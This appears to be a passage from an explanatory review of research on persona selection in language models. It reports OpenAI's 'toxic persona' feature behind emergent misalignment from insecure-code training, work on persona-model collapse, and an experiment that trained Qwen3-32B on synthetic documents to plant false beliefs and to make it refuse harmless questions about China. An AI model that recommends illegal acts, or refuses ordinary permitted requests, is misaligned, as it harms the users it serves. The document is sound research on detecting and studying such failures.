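The strongest of these features, which OpenAI calls the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. OpenAI reports that subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment, almost completely in models trained on insecure code but less in those trained on bad legal information.

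Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Different features affected different behaviours. The toxic feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, whereas a satire feature did increase them. No single feature reproduced the full range of bad behaviour in any of the misaligned models.

These results are good evidence for persona selection, because the features came from pretraining text and steering them changed the model's behaviour. However, steering strong enough to cause misalignment also makes some answers incoherent, so the researchers limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

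The feature could also reveal a change before it appeared in the model's behaviour. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests still found 0% misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A refusal test might similarly miss a persona that training had begun to strengthen.

The same comparison would help explain the Catholic results. If features of religious belief became equally active in both Catholic models, that would support the permission explanation. A larger increase in their activity in the model that refused more would suggest that the non-moral refusals had strengthened the character.

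Zhong and Li (2026) found a more direct link between persona and refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, they showed that shifting the persona of two small chat models changed whether the models expressed refusals.

### Damage to other characters

The toxic feature suggests that harmful training selects a darker character. Costa and Vicente found further signs of damage to other characters, which they call persona-model collapse. Besides becoming less consistent within a role, their misaligned models gave more extreme answers to the moral questionnaire. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

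When repeated answers varied after secure training, they usually differed by a single point on the six-point scale. After insecure training, about half or more of the varying answers, depending on the model, differed by at least two points. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this, because the misaligned models showed no detectable drop on a broad knowledge test.

Costa and Vicente then looked inside Qwen3-235B. They gave the original, secure and insecure versions 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded the internal state each one produced. To summarise how varied those states were, they used the participation ratio:

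PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the personas vary equally along two directions, with λ values of 2 and 2, the ratio is 16 / 8, or 2. If most of the variation is along one of them, with values of 3 and 1, the ratio is 16 / 10, or 1.6. A lower ratio means the personas differ in fewer ways.

At the final layer, insecure training lowered the ratio to 10.5% below the original model's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one from secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. The researchers trained one model of each kind, so this is modest evidence.

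Moving every persona the same distance towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift can't explain the drop. But persona selection doesn't require a uniform shift, so the drop isn't evidence against it.

Harmless persona data might cause some of the same damage, since training on secure code also made answers more extreme. A model trained on a vegetarian persona might become worse at judging degree and refuse a recipe containing a little gelatine as firmly as one for a pig roast. Tests should therefore include both mild and obvious conflicts with the persona's worldview. If the model refused both equally often, its refusals might reflect this poorer judgement more than vegetarian principles.

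### Playing the assistant or being it

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment comparing two views of how a model relates to its usual assistant character. The first is that the model predicts what the character would do, including mistakes the model itself could avoid, and the second is that the model simply is the character and uses everything it knows.

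To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 generated documents stating that Qwen holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. One set, for example, stated that Qwen wrongly thinks a particular enzyme works without lipoic acid. The researchers then questioned the model under system prompts that called it either Qwen or Claude.

The model reported that Qwen makes this mistake whether the prompt called it Qwen or Claude, but it was more likely to make the mistake itself when called Qwen. In sample answers that the researchers picked for contrast, it said the enzyme doesn't need lipoic acid when called Qwen, and that it does when called Claude. False beliefs that could harm a user had much less effect, and so did one harmless belief, about haemoglobin. Putting the documents in the prompt instead of training on them didn't lead the model to adopt the false beliefs.

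The researchers conclude that the model is mostly its persona, with some element of prediction. They had thought a stronger effect was possible and call the result negative. One reader objected that developers train models not to state falsehoods, and that this training could suppress a predicted mistake. The reader suggested testing traits that developers have little reason to suppress, such as favourite colours.

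Two further tests concerned refusals. In the first, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and taught it that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model predicting Qwen should decline to answer questions about those facts, even though it has learned the answers.

| System prompt | Refusals citing the knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Named as Claude | 2% |
| Named as Qwen, short prompt | 5% |
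| Named as Qwen, long prompt | 6% |
| Told to role-play Qwen | 17% |

Before the model learned the facts, it refused between 36% and 56% of the time. Whether the model had learned the facts therefore affected refusals much more than whether its character was supposed to know them. These refusals were over missing information, so refusals on principle might follow a different pattern.

The second test is closer to a contrary question. The researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen refuses harmless questions about China, such as what to know before attending a funeral there. The training contained no examples of Qwen refusing. Afterwards, the model refused such questions more often when the system prompt called it Qwen.

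A model can therefore learn to refuse harmless requests from descriptions alone. However, the documents described the behaviour directly, as in the Pangolin experiment, whereas a vegetarian's opinions don't. The model may also have treated the name in the system prompt as an instruction to act the way Qwen reportedly acts. The researchers suggest training the identity into the model and testing it without a system prompt.
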